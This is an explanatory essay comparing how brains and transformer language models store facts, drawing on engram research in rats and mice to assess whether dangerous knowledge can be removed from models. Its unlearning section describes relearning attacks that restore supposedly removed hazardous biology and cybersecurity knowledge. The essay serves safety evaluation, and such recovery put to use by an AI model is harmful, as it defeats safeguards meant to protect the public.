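# Localized engrams or distributed traces: where neural networks store facts, and what that means for removing dangerous knowledge

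## The question, and four answers that predict different things

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training adjusts its billions of numbers, called weights, until the model can complete many facts. A fact here has a subject, a relation and an answer. For example, given the words "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the model continues with "German". Training finds weights that produce the right answers, but nobody assigns each fact a place in the network, so researchers have to work out afterwards how the facts are stored.

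Where a model stores facts matters when a developer wants to remove some of its knowledge and keep the rest. For example, a model that helps with vaccine research may also be able to explain how to make a virus more dangerous. If the dangerous facts are stored in separate weights, the developer needs to find those weights, but if the same weights also store ordinary virology, deleting the dangerous facts will remove some of that virology too.

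Neuroscientists have likewise argued for about a century over whether a memory is stored in particular cells or spread through a large mass of tissue, so that it would survive the loss of any small part.

### Semon's engram and Lashley's lesions

In 1904 Richard Semon, a German physician and biologist, proposed that a stimulus leaves a permanent change in nervous tissue, which he called the engram. The word now means the lasting physical change that learning produces and recall depends on. Semon used a separate word, ecphory, for the passage of an engram "from a latent to a manifest state", as Engelhardt and Levy (2023) recount in *The memory engram*. The distinction between storage and retrieval is important for removal, because a memory can fail to appear either when the engram is gone or when nothing triggers its retrieval. Semon did not try to find the engram, and he thought tracing it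 to the molecular level was "a hopeless undertaking", in a passage that Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020) quote in *Memory engrams*.

The American psychologist Karl Lashley tried to locate memories in the brain by destroying tissue and measuring what the animal had lost. According to *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, he knew Semon's book and popularized the word "engram", though he dismissed the theory behind it.

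In one experiment from *Studies of cerebral function in learning*, Lashley (1926) trained rats to enter a lit compartment with food and avoid a dark one where they were punished. Each rat had ten trials a day until it made thirty correct choices in a row. Lashley then burned away part of the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, on both sides, varying the size and position of the damage between rats. Seven days later he retrained the 49 rats in his main group to the same standard and counted their trials and errors. The less practice a rat needed the second time, the more of the memory had survived. Psychologists call this a savings measure.

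The rats had needed an average of 128 trials to learn the habit and needed 45 to relearn it. Many with small lesions showed no loss, while those with large ones often needed as many trials as they had at first. The rank correlation between the extent of the lesion and the errors in retraining was 0.72. The position of the lesion hardly mattered. When Lashley overlaid the brain maps of the seven worst-affected rats, they shared only one small patch of damage, and seven other rats had lost that whole patch and made no more than two errors. The 21 rats that made five errors or fewer had, between them, lost almost every part of the occipital third. Blindness does not explain the loss well either, since another 48 rats that received similar lesions before any training learned the task as quickly as healthy animals.

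Lashley came to describe such results with two terms, and W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes his definitions. Equipotentiality is the capacity of any intact part to carry out functions lost when other parts are destroyed. Mass action means that performance falls in proportion to the extent of the injury. A few years after the occipital experiment, Lashley concluded in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930) that memory belongs to the total mass of tissue and not to individual cells.

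Later accounts often overstate Lashley's findings. ICLR Blogposts' *In Search of the Engram in LLMs*, which applies Semon's idea of the engram to language models, credits Lashley with showing that memory extends throughout the brain. His rat experiments support a narrower claim, that the engram is spread out within one region. The habit survived when he destroyed the frontal, temporal or parietal cortex alone, and he wrote in 1926 that the engram "has a definite localization". He kept that restriction in his well-known 1950 lecture, which *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) summarizes as the view that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex.

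Lashley's maze experiments, the more famous evidence, have held up less well. In 1929 he reported that rats with less than 10 percent of the cortex destroyed showed no significant loss of a maze habit, wherever the damage lay. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reanalyzed the published scores and brain diagrams. Among rats with lesions of 11.6 to 14.9 percent, the five with damage where the parietal and occipital areas meet made significantly more errors after surgery, and the four with little or no damage there did not. The groups were small, but a new experiment had similar results. Thomas and Weir (1975), in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, operated on 17 rats and gave five more a sham operation. Small parietal or medial frontal lesions impaired memory of the maze, whereas lesions at the frontal pole did not. Lesion size still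 mattered, since the deficits were slight compared with those of Lashley's rats with larger lesions. Josselyn and Tonegawa add that a rat can solve such a maze in more than one way, so a rat that has lost one kind of memory may still solve it using another. A lesion can therefore damage part of an engram without changing the rat's score.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a running representation, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This list starts as a code for the token, and each layer updates it by adding to its numbers. A layer has two main components. Attention moves information between positions, so that the position of "is" can use what earlier layers computed at "Merkel". The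 MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the running representation at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, and the model uses them to compute a new set of numbers, called activations, for each text it processes. In Semon's terms, the weights hold whatever is latent and the activations are what becomes manifest. A developer must change the weights to remove knowledge permanently, but much of the evidence about where knowledge is stored comes from experiments on activations.

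Researchers often look for facts in the MLP layers because of a resemblance that *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out. An MLP layer has almost the same mathematical form as an older kind of network built to store and look up items. Write x for the running representation at one position. Each neuron i in the layer has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, both made of weights. The layer compares x with every key, passes the result through a simple function f that suppresses negative numbers, and adds up the values in proportion:

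mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

output = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ

The paper conjectured that each key matches a pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens likely to come next. If so, some key would match "Merkel" together with "mother tongue", and its value would push the running representation towards "German". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the layer as the same sum plus a constant, and notes that a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the running representation has numbers.

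The formula also implies that switching off neuron i changes the output by −mᵢvᵢ on every input for which mᵢ is not zero. This affects only one fact if the neuron is active only for Merkel's mother tongue, but a thousand patterns if it is active for all of them. The sum permits either case, since "German" could come from one large term or from several hundred small ones. Calling the MLP layer a memory therefore doesn't settle whether facts are localized.

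### Three meanings of "localized"

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "localization" in different senses. Representational localization means that an observer can read the information from a small set of units, usually by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on their activations. Causal localization means that intervening on a small set of units changes whether the model expresses the knowledge. Editable localization means that changing a small region of weights alters that knowledge without affecting the rest of what the model knows.

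The same fact can be localized in a different place under each definition. Suppose a probe recovers a politician's mother tongue, "German", from ten neurons in layer 5. Switching those neurons off doesn't change the model's answer, because the model has the same information elsewhere, but switching off a group of neurons in layer 15 makes it answer incorrectly. Editing the weights of layer 15, however, also corrupts its answers about other politicians' mother tongues, and only edits to layer 8 change this fact without affecting the others. The fact is then representationally localized in layer 5, causally in layer 15 and editably in layer 8. Developers directly need only editable localization, and evidence for either of the other two kinds does not guarantee it.

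### Unlearning and the relearning test

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned a chosen body of data, called the forget set. The retain set is the data on which the model's behavior should not change. The ideal result is the model that the developer would have obtained by training from scratch without the forget set. Each such retraining costs as much as building the original model, so in practice developers alter the finished model to approximate that result.

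A model that no longer gives the answer may still contain it. To check, researchers use a relearning test, in which they briefly train the model further to see whether the removed knowledge returns faster than the model could learn it from scratch. This is a savings measure, like the one Lashley used on his rats. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five widely used unlearning methods to the three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, with 5 percent of a dataset as the forget set and 10 percent as the retain set. Later fine-tuning restored a substantial part of the supposedly removed knowledge, and in most of the models even harmless fine-tuning did so.

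Relearning tests are easy to misread. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model at four different sites to suppress a memorized secret, then trained it on the secret again. The secret came back after one to three training steps, compared with two for the unedited model, and the paper takes this speed as proof that nothing had been removed. The step counts alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because a network may be able to memorize one short string from scratch in a few steps. They need to be compared with the count for a model that never saw the secret, just as Lashley's relearning scores need to be compared with the scores of rats that had never learned the habit. The paper's probe result is more persuasive, because the probe kept a perfect score on the edited model throughout.

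Retraining a model on a removed fact teaches it that fact, so a better design retrains on some of the removed facts and tests others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) scores recovery on held-out questions. It compares methods at equal levels of forgetting because gains from different starting scores are hard to compare.

Slow relearning does not always mean successful removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on 11 altered versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Two versions whose internal changes were concentrated on the target material regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Versions with large internal changes on general material regained little, because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Failure to relearn a fact is therefore evidence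 of removal only if the model can still perform other tasks.

### Four answers and what each predicts

A model could hold a fact in at least four ways, and a developer who tries to remove that fact should see a different result in each case.

| Answer | Size of edit needed | Damage to unrelated knowledge | Does the choice of site matter? | Relearning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact site | Small | Almost none | Yes, decisively | As slow as learning afresh |
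| Redundant sites | Small for each copy, but every copy must go | Little | Yes, and missing one copy spoils the result | Fast if a copy remains, slow if none does |
| Overlapping traces | Large or widely spread | Grows with the amount removed | Little, within the region that holds the traces | Fast, unless the edit has damaged the model generally |
| Access point | Small | Little, except for knowledge reached the same way | Yes | Fast, with untrained facts returning too |

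Under the compact-site answer, one or a few terms in the MLP sum supply "German", and the neurons responsible are inactive on all other inputs. Deleting those neurons therefore removes the fact without changing other outputs. As a control, an edit of equal size at a random site should leave the fact intact. Because no trace of the fact survives deletion, the edited model would relearn it no faster than a model that never learned it would learn it.

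If a fact is stored at redundant sites, several separate sets of weights can each produce the answer. An experimenter who deletes one and sees no change may wrongly conclude that it held nothing. If any one copy is enough, the answer survives until the last copy is deleted, but if the copies' contributions add up, it weakens a little with each deletion. Lashley had earlier explained his results by duplicate paths of this kind scattered through the cortex, but he came to doubt the idea in 1926.

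The overlapping-traces answer is the least favourable to a developer, and a small calculation shows why. Take a matrix of weights W that stores facts by adding one product for each, W = Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ, where each key kⱼ has length one and retrieves the value vⱼ. Removing fact a means subtracting vₐkₐᵀ. When the model then looks up another fact b, the result shifts by

−(kₐ · k_b)vₐ

If the two keys are at right angles, the shift is zero and fact b is unharmed, even though the subtraction may have altered every weight in the matrix. So a fact can be spread over all the weights and still be removed without harming others. Overlap between keys causes the damage. A space with d dimensions has room for only d keys at right angles to one another, so if a network stores more than d facts this way, some keys must overlap. Superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, depends on the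 same geometry.

If two facts overlap by 0.1 and their values have equal length, removing one disturbs the other by a tenth of its value's strength, which it may well survive. Removing a thousand facts that each overlap with it by 0.1, and whose values point in unrelated directions, disturbs it by 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.2 times its value's strength. A method that deletes single facts neatly could therefore fail on a whole subject. If a developer stops early to protect the retain set, part of the forget set stays in the shared weights, and a little training can rebuild the forget set from what remains.

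Lashley found that memory loss increased smoothly with lesion size. This result fits overlapping traces, but it fits equally well with redundant copies whose effects add up. To tell the two explanations apart, he would have needed to teach each rat several habits and see whether the same lesion weakened them all, but he tested only one habit.

An access point is a small site that lets the prompt reach a fact stored elsewhere. A neuron might respond to "Merkel" and trigger retrieval of what other layers store about her. Switching it off removes the answer "German", and probably her birthplace and profession too, without affecting answers about other people. On ordinary questions this looks like deletion from a compact site, but the facts are still stored, and a different wording or a direct intervention on later layers might retrieve them. Neuroscientists have found something comparable in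 amnesic mice, called a silent engram, where natural cues no longer retrieve a memory but artificial stimulation of its cells does. Retraining on a few of the lost facts should restore access to others that were not in the retraining data. Overlapping traces can also produce this recovery, but they do not predict that a small edit could hide one person's facts without affecting other people's.

Different answers can also be true at different scales. Lashley could localize the rats' habit to the occipital third of the cortex, but not to any particular place within it. Similarly, a model might store most of its virology in a few layers but mix it thoroughly with other biology within them. Finding those layers would be progress, but it would not be enough to let the developer remove the virology without damaging the other biology.

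## Tagging and reactivating a fear memory in mice

Lashley's lesions destroyed every cell in the damaged area, whether or not it had taken part in learning. Neuroscientists can now mark the cells that are active while an animal learns something and later switch those cells on or off.

Most of this work uses one simple memory, created by a procedure called contextual fear conditioning. An experimenter puts a mouse in an unfamiliar chamber and gives it a few electric shocks through the floor. The mouse learns to fear the context, meaning the chamber with its particular look, smell and floor. When it returns the next day, it freezes, standing still for long stretches. The share of time it spends freezing is the usual measure of how strongly it remembers.

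### How the tagging works

The method relies on a gene named c-fos, which neurons switch on briefly after strong activity. Reijmers, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *Localization of a Stable Neural Correlate of Associative Memory*, introduced a mouse in which this brief signal leaves a lasting tag. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, then made the tag controllable by light. Their version works in five steps:

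1. The mice carry an added gene that copies the behavior of c-fos. Whenever a neuron switches c-fos on, it also makes a protein called tTA.
2. The experimenters inject a virus that brings in the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a channel that opens in blue light. A neuron makes this channel only if tTA attaches to a stretch of DNA in front of the gene.
3. The drug doxycycline, mixed into the food, stops tTA from attaching. While the mice eat it, their active neurons stay untagged.
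4. The experimenters remove the drug a day or two before training and restore it straight afterwards. Neurons that are active in this window make the channel and keep it for at least five days.
5. An optical fiber above the injected region delivers blue light. The channels open, positively charged ions flow in, and the tagged neurons fire.

### Light in a neutral chamber

Liu and colleagues tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which mice and people need for memories of places and events. Only 2 to 4 percent of the main cells in the dentate gyrus are active when an animal is in any one place, and different places activate different cells.

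The mice first spent five days getting used to chamber A, where they froze very little with the light on or off. The experimenters then opened the tagging window and shocked the mice in a different chamber, B. Over the next five days, the mice returned to chamber A, where they had never been shocked, and the experimenters turned the light on for three minutes at a time. The mice froze about 15 percent of the time while the light was on, significantly more than while it was off.

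Some control mice went through the same procedure without shocks, and light did not make them freeze. They had as many tagged cells as the shocked mice. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) likewise reports that about 6 percent of dentate cells switch on c-fos in a new chamber, with or without shocks. Other control mice received the shocks, but their tag was a fluorescent protein without the channel. They did not freeze either, so the light itself was not frightening them.

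In the most informative control, mice explored a harmless chamber, C, while the tagging window was open, and received shocks in B after it had closed. These mice had a fear memory, but their light-sensitive cells had been tagged during a different experience, and light did not make them freeze. Liu and colleagues found that the cells active in C overlapped with those active in B no more than chance would predict.

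Light caused less freezing than the real chamber, where mice that have been shocked typically freeze about 60 percent of the time. Shortening the tagging window from two days to one raised light-driven freezing to about 25 percent. The shorter window at least halved the number of cells tagged while the mice were in their home cages, so those irrelevant cells may have been interfering. Tagging cells and delivering light on both sides of the brain raised freezing to about 35 percent.

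### Attaching fear to the wrong place

If the tagged cells represent a particular chamber, activating them should affect the mouse somewhat like being in that chamber does. In *Implanting false memories* (2013), Ramirez tested this by tagging the dentate cells that were active while mice were in chamber A. The next day, the mice received shocks in chamber B while light activated the tagged cells. Afterwards they froze in A, where they had never been shocked, but not in an unfamiliar chamber C.

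The false memory was specific to the tagged place. In a second version, the mice explored both A and C before the shocks and still froze only in A. When the experimenters tagged the cells for C instead, the mice froze only in C. Mice without the channel, or without light during the shocks, did not develop the false memory. In an apparatus with two chambers, mice also showed the false memory by avoiding the chamber whose cells had been active during the shocks.

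This is stronger evidence than freezing triggered by light, because the final test used no light and the ordinary sights and smells of chamber A brought back the fear. The light-driven activity must therefore have resembled the brain's normal response to chamber A closely enough for the shock to become linked to the real place. These mice also froze less in chamber B than mice that had received the same shocks without light, so the false memory weakened the true one. Two natural cues, such as a tone and a flash, can compete in the same way when both accompany a shock.

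The same procedure failed in CA1, a later stage of the hippocampus. The groups of cells active in chambers A and C overlapped by only about 1 percent in the dentate gyrus, but by about 30 percent in CA1. The procedure might have failed because that much overlap blurs the difference between the two chambers. Ramirez suggests another explanation, that CA1 relies more on the timing of activity, which a steady train of light pulses does not reproduce.

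### Four criteria for an engram

Neuroscientists use slightly different checklists for deciding whether a group of cells is part of an engram. Guan, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory ...*, require all the items on theirs, whereas Guskjolen and Cembrowski (2023), in *Engram neurons*, observe that studies typically ask for two or more. Between them the lists contain four tests of how the cells behave:

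- **Specificity:** the cells are a small subset, and one particular memory activates them.
- **Reactivation:** cells that were active during learning become active again during recall.
- **Sufficiency:** activating the cells artificially produces recall without the natural cue.
- **Necessity:** silencing the cells prevents or weakens recall even when the natural cue is present.

Both lists also require that learning leave a lasting physical change in the cells. That change is the engram, and a tag that records only activity cannot detect it.

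Liu's light test meets the sufficiency criterion, and the mice whose cells were tagged in chamber C provide evidence of specificity. Reijmers and colleagues had already found evidence of reactivation. They tagged cells that were active during fear conditioning in the basolateral amygdala, a region that helps link a cue with danger, and later checked which cells were active when the mice recalled the fear. More of the tagged cells became active again than chance would predict, and mice with more reactivated cells froze more. This correlation does not show that reactivation caused the freezing, since a more frightened mouse might simply have a more active amygdala.

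Recall also reactivates only some of the tagged cells. *Brain cells activated, reactivated in learning and memory*, from UC Davis, describes a later experiment on the hippocampus in which about 40 percent of the tagged cells became active again at recall. The researchers saw no sign of reactivation in a new environment. The other 60 percent may have been irrelevant cells that happened to be active during the tagging window, or recall may need only part of an engram.

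Liu and colleagues did not test whether the tagged dentate cells were necessary for recall. They doubted it, because information can also reach CA1 directly from the cortex and because their laboratory had bred mice that formed and recalled contextual fear without the usual signals from the dentate gyrus to CA3, the next stage. However, Christine Denny and colleagues found that silencing tagged dentate cells during recall reduced freezing, according to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026). The two results could both hold if other routes can compensate when the dentate gyrus is disabled throughout learning, but not when its cells are suddenly silenced at recall. Other experimenters have killed cells instead of silencing them, in studies of how the brain chooses its engram cells.

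### Amnesia that light can reverse

A memory normally becomes permanent only if neurons make new proteins soon after the event. A drug that blocks this synthesis causes amnesia, and for decades the standard explanation was that the engram had never become stable. Tomás Ryan and others in the MIT laboratory where Liu and Ramirez worked tested that explanation in 2015. Ryan recounts the experiment in *where is the engram*.

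The experimenters tagged dentate cells while mice received shocks in chamber B. Right after the shocks, they injected some of the mice with anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, and the rest with salt water. The next day, the anisomycin mice froze much less in chamber B than the others. The day after that, the experimenters put all the mice in a neutral chamber and switched on the light, and both groups froze equally. A day later, the anisomycin mice still showed amnesia in chamber B, so activating the memory with light had not restored natural recall.

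The result held with a different drug and with tagged cells in CA1 or the amygdala, and light still recovered the memory eight days after training. In other mice, the experimenters silenced CA1 during the shocks, which prevented learning, and light could not produce the missing memory.

The physical differences between the groups suggest why. In normal mice, the tagged cells had stronger incoming connections than their untagged neighbors and more dendritic spines, the small bumps where many of these connections sit. The tagged cells in amnesic mice had neither. But the pattern of wiring survived. Tagged dentate cells still connected preferentially to tagged cells in CA3, and activating the dentate cells with light reactivated engram cells in CA3 and the amygdala as well as it did in normal mice.

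Ryan concludes that changes in connection strength make a memory easier or harder to reach without destroying it. On this account, the specific pattern of connections between engram cells holds the information, and strong incoming connections let natural cues reach those cells. Josselyn and Tonegawa classify memories that natural cues cannot reach as silent engrams. In Semon's terms, the engram remains but ecphory (retrieval) fails.

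The amnesia was not total. When the amnesic mice returned to chamber B, some engram cells in CA3 and the amygdala still reactivated, fewer than in normal mice but more than expected by chance. The drug may therefore have weakened the engram rather than blocked access to it. Light that activates many tagged cells together could be a strong enough cue to retrieve a weak memory. The equal freezing in the two groups counts against this, but the time a mouse spends motionless is a coarse measure of what it remembers. Gisquet-Verrier (2022), in *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, points out that a wider theory that forgetting is a loss of access to memories rests mainly on tagging experiments like this one.

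Other kinds of memory loss give similar results. Mice normally forget what they learned in infancy, but in *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), shining light on cells tagged when the mice were 17 days old made them freeze at 63 days. Light also recovered a lost memory in mice with an early form of Alzheimer's-like disease. The review *Optogenetics* reports that experimenters also used light to strengthen the incoming connections of the tagged cells in these mice. Dendritic spines and long-term memory both returned, as expected if weak incoming connections keep a memory out of reach.

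### One memory in many regions

These experiments each examined a few regions that researchers already suspected were involved. In *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, Roy, Park and colleagues (2022) searched 247 regions for traces of one contextual fear memory. They tagged active cells in three groups of mice: one that stayed in its home cage, one that underwent conditioning, and one that recalled the fear a day after conditioning. They then made the brains transparent, imaged them whole, and used software to count the tagged cells.

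In 117 regions, conditioning and recall each activated significantly more cells than staying in the home cage. The team ranked these regions by a score it called an engram index. Because different cells could have been active each time, the team ran a second experiment, tagging cells during conditioning and staining for cells active at recall three days later. In 88 regions, the two sets of cells overlapped more than expected by chance. Results were consistent between the two analyses for about 60 percent of the regions.

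The team then used light to test 12 regions, with 11 mice in each group:

| Regions tested | Result of the earlier screens | Did light cause freezing? |
|---|---|---|
| CA1 and basolateral amygdala | Already known to hold engram cells | Yes |
| Seven regions new to engram research, in the thalamus, hypothalamus, frontal cortex, midbrain and brainstem | Passed both screens | Yes, in all seven |
| Mediodorsal thalamus | Low but significant index, no significant reactivation | No |
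| Primary visual cortex and the part of the touch cortex that serves the whiskers | Failed both screens | No |

Shining light on randomly tagged cells in the successful regions did not cause freezing. The screens therefore predicted the effects of light well, but nobody has yet tested most of the 117 candidate regions this way.

The rate of the light pulses also mattered. Stimulating CA1 worked at 4 pulses a second but not at 20, the rate that works in the dentate gyrus, and rates close to a region's natural firing rate generally worked. An experimenter who stimulates the right cells at an ineffective rate may therefore conclude, mistakenly, that they hold no memory.

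The periaqueductal gray, one of the seven new regions, calls for more caution because this midbrain area helps produce freezing itself. Mice freeze during conditioning, so tagging at that time will label cells that drive the response as well as any that belong to the memory. Random tagging is a weak control here because it will label fewer of those response cells.

Finally, Roy and colleagues used a drug instead of light to reactivate tagged cells in several regions at once. The mice recalled the memory more strongly than when the drug activated cells in only some of those regions. Natural recall also engages many regions together, which may help explain why shining light on the dentate gyrus alone produced less freezing than the real chamber did.

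### Cells from separate moments of learning

Guan and colleagues warned that a tagging window of a day or more mixes cells for the memory with cells that responded to unrelated events. Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, narrowed the window to seconds. Their method tags a neuron only if blue light reaches it while its internal calcium is high, which happens when the neuron is firing. They could then reactivate the tagged cells with yellow light.

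They tagged CA1 cells at a different moment of conditioning in each of four groups of mice: while the mice explored the chamber before any shock, during the shocks, while they froze after the shocks, and while they were not freezing after the shocks. For the last two groups, a computer tracked each mouse's posture and switched the tagging light on and off to match. The groups had similar proportions of tagged cells. The next day, in a neutral chamber, light made the mice freeze only if their cells had been tagged during the shocks or during freezing.

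The team then repeated the tagging with a light-sensitive protein that silences cells, and returned the mice to the original chamber. Silencing the cells tagged during the shocks or during freezing reduced recall, but silencing those tagged in the other two periods did not. The same groups of cells therefore met both the sufficiency and necessity criteria, and the number of tagged cells could not explain the difference.

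Surprisingly, reactivating cells tagged before the shocks did not bring back the fear memory, even though the mouse learns what the chamber is like during that period. Giving the mice longer to explore before tagging did not change the result. Yet silencing CA1 during the same period impaired memory the next day. Forming a memory can therefore require activity in cells that cannot later bring it back. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the shock may change which CA1 cells represent the chamber.

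### Does the memory lie in the tagged cells?

The 2012 experiment showed that activating certain cells is enough to make a mouse freeze. *Light activates ingrained fear memories* quotes Xu Liu drawing a bolder conclusion from it, that "memories really do reside in very specific brain cells". Reaching that conclusion requires ruling out several other explanations.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the light triggers a reflex. Two results are evidence against this. Light did not cause freezing in mice that had explored without shocks, or in mice that had not learned because CA1 was silenced. Josselyn and Tonegawa cite the second result in answer to this objection. Pouget and colleagues added two more direct tests. In one, mice received shocks immediately on entering a chamber, too soon to learn to fear it, and reactivating the cells tagged during those shocks did not cause freezing.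 In the other, an overhead threat made mice freeze by instinct without forming a lasting memory of the place, and reactivating the cells tagged during that freezing had no effect the next day. At least in CA1, cells that are active during a shock or while freezing can drive freezing later only if the mouse has also learned something.

Freezing in response to light could reflect either a memory of a particular place or a general state of fear. The false-memory experiment points to a memory of place, because those mice feared one harmless chamber and not another. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* (2022) reports similar evidence from an experiment without fear. Mice saw objects in certain positions and, a day later, no longer noticed that one had moved. When light activated the output of the CA3 cells tagged during learning, the mice explored the moved object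 more than the other, which they could do only by using information about where it had been.

It is much harder to show that the information is in the tagged cells and not somewhere they connect to. Liu and colleagues proposed that the dentate cells represent only the chamber, and that the link between chamber and shock forms in the amygdala. The review *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* also suggests that light on the dentate gyrus may work by activating amygdala cells that store the association. Guskjolen and Cembrowski describe a broader version of this idea, called indexing theory, in which hippocampal cells record which pattern of activity occurred across the cortex during an event, and reactivating those cells restores the pattern.

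The stimulation somewhat supports this view. As Guan and colleagues note, an event unfolds in time, but 20 identical pulses a second carry no sequence. If the mouse recalls a sequence, its order must come from the connections among the cells or from the circuits they activate. Silencing experiments cannot show whether the cells hold the memory's address or its contents, because blocking either would stop retrieval.

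Of the four answers, the evidence best fits the one that treats any single group of tagged cells as an access point to the memory. Stimulating a few percent of the cells in one region can start recall, and the activity spreads to engram cells elsewhere. In mice with amnesia, direct stimulation can trigger recall even when natural cues fail. Roy's map makes it unlikely that the whole memory is stored in one compact site in the dentate gyrus, although studying that region alone can give that impression.

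Redundant sites partly explain the results, because light in any of at least nine regions made the mice freeze, and stimulating several regions together strengthened the freezing. However, the regions are connected, so triggering recall from any of them does not mean that each holds a complete copy of the memory. Silencing cells in the dentate gyrus or CA1 alone also weakens recall, which should not happen if any one copy were enough.

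These experiments provide less evidence about overlapping traces. The 30 percent overlap in CA1 shows that memories there share cells, and Josselyn and Tonegawa's definition allows an engram cell to serve other memories too. To learn how this sharing affects editing, an experimenter would have to remove one memory and measure the damage to the others. Switching cells on, or silencing them for a few minutes, shows at most causal localization, not editable localization.

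## How the brain chooses which cells hold a memory

Tagging shows which cells were active during learning, but not why those cells were active rather than their neighbors. Sheena Josselyn's laboratory in Toronto and Alcino Silva's in Los Angeles studied this by altering some cells before an animal was trained, then checking whether the memory formed in those cells.

Most of their experiments used auditory fear conditioning, in which a mouse hears a tone and then receives a shock. A single pairing is enough to leave a strong memory, and the mouse later freezes when it hears the tone again. This memory depends on the lateral amygdala. About 70 percent of the neurons there receive the relevant sensory signals, but only about a quarter show changes related to learning, according to *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace*. Neuroscientists use the term "allocation" for the process that determines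 which of the eligible neurons join the memory.

### Raising CREB in a few cells

CREB is a protein that controls the activity of genes, and animals need it to form lasting memories. Josselyn (2010), in *Continuing the search for the engram*, recalls the early puzzle of why raising CREB in only about 15 percent of lateral amygdala neurons greatly improved rats' memory. One possible explanation was that the memory formed mainly in the altered cells.

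Han, Kushner and colleagues (2007) tested this in mice. They injected a virus carrying the gene for CREB and a fluorescent marker, and the virus entered a random 10 to 20 percent of lateral amygdala neurons. After training the mice, they looked for RNA from the Arc gene. This RNA stays in a cell's nucleus for only a few minutes after the cell is active, so by collecting brains five minutes after a tone test, they could see which cells had responded to the tone.

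In normal mice, cells with extra CREB were 3 times as likely as their neighbors to contain Arc RNA. In mutant mice with very little CREB of their own, they were 10 times as likely. Cells that received a defective form of CREB, which interferes with the normal protein, were one-twelfth as likely as their neighbors to contain it. Extra CREB had no such effect without training, so it was not simply switching Arc on.

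The mutant mice usually learn this task poorly, but extra CREB in that small share of cells raised their freezing to a normal level. In normal mice, extra CREB strengthened the memory after weak training. The defective CREB did not harm normal mice's memory, perhaps because the other 80 percent of cells were enough to store it.

### Why excitable cells have an advantage

Zhou, Won and colleagues (2009), in *CREB regulates excitability and the allocation of memory to subsets of neurons*, found that extra CREB makes a neuron more excitable, so it fires more readily in response to the same input. When they passed a fixed current into neurons in slices of amygdala, 62 percent of the cells with extra CREB fired more than six times, compared with 19 percent of control cells. The altered cells' incoming connections were no stronger than their neighbors' in untrained mice but were stronger after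 training, which suggests that the cells were more excitable before learning strengthened their connections.

The same team showed that the altered cells must be active during learning to gain a special role in the memory. In this experiment, the virus also carried a fruit fly receptor that let the experimenters briefly silence the infected cells with a drug. Mice that never received the drug froze for 70 percent of the tone. Silencing the cells during the memory test reduced freezing. Silencing them during training lowered later freezing to 47 percent, and silencing them again at the test made no further difference, because the memory had formed without a special role for the altered cells.

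These results fit the idea that cells compete to join a memory, with each cell that joins taking the place of another. Zhou and colleagues note that extra CREB seems to change which cells join but not how many. According to *How Fear Memory is Updated* (2025), active engram cells often inhibit the recruitment of other cells, which could explain how the competition works. Guskjolen and Cembrowski describe experiments in which directly raising some cells' excitability, without altering CREB, also made them more likely to join.

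### Killing the cells after training

If the memory depends on the cells with extra CREB, killing them after training should remove it. Josselyn's laboratory tested this in *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009).

The method uses diphtheria toxin, which kills a cell only if the cell has a particular receptor. Mouse cells normally lack a working version, so the team used mice with an inactive gene for the monkey receptor. The virus carried CREB and an enzyme that activates this gene, so that injected toxin would kill the infected cells and spare the rest. In the control group, the virus carried the enzyme without CREB, so the toxin killed a similar number of cells, but these were no more likely than others to join the memory. In both groups, fewer than 15 percent of lateral amygdala neurons died.

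After strong training, the mice that lost their high-CREB cells froze very little at the tone when tested 2, 5 and 12 days later. The control mice still froze strongly in all three tests. Josselyn describes several checks on the result:

- When the toxin killed the high-CREB cells before training, the mice learned normally.
- Mice that had lost the memory could learn to fear the tone again, and then froze as much as control mice.
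- When the experimenters added CREB only after training and then killed those cells, the memory survived.
- The memory loss did not depend on testing the mice just before the injection. This matters because recalling a memory can make it temporarily vulnerable to drugs that block protein synthesis, as diphtheria toxin does.

The 2007 figures give a rough idea of how much of the memory each group lost. Suppose 15 percent of the neurons carry extra CREB and each is three times as likely as its neighbors to join the memory. Their share of the memory's cells is then

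(0.15 × 3) / (0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 1) ≈ 0.35

Killing the high-CREB cells would destroy about 35 percent of the memory's cells in the lateral amygdala, while killing the same number of random cells would destroy about 15 percent. Both groups of animals may therefore have lost part of the engram, with the high-CREB group losing more. Each high-CREB cell may also have mattered more because its connections had strengthened more. Either way, the cells remaining in the high-CREB group were not enough to produce normal recall.

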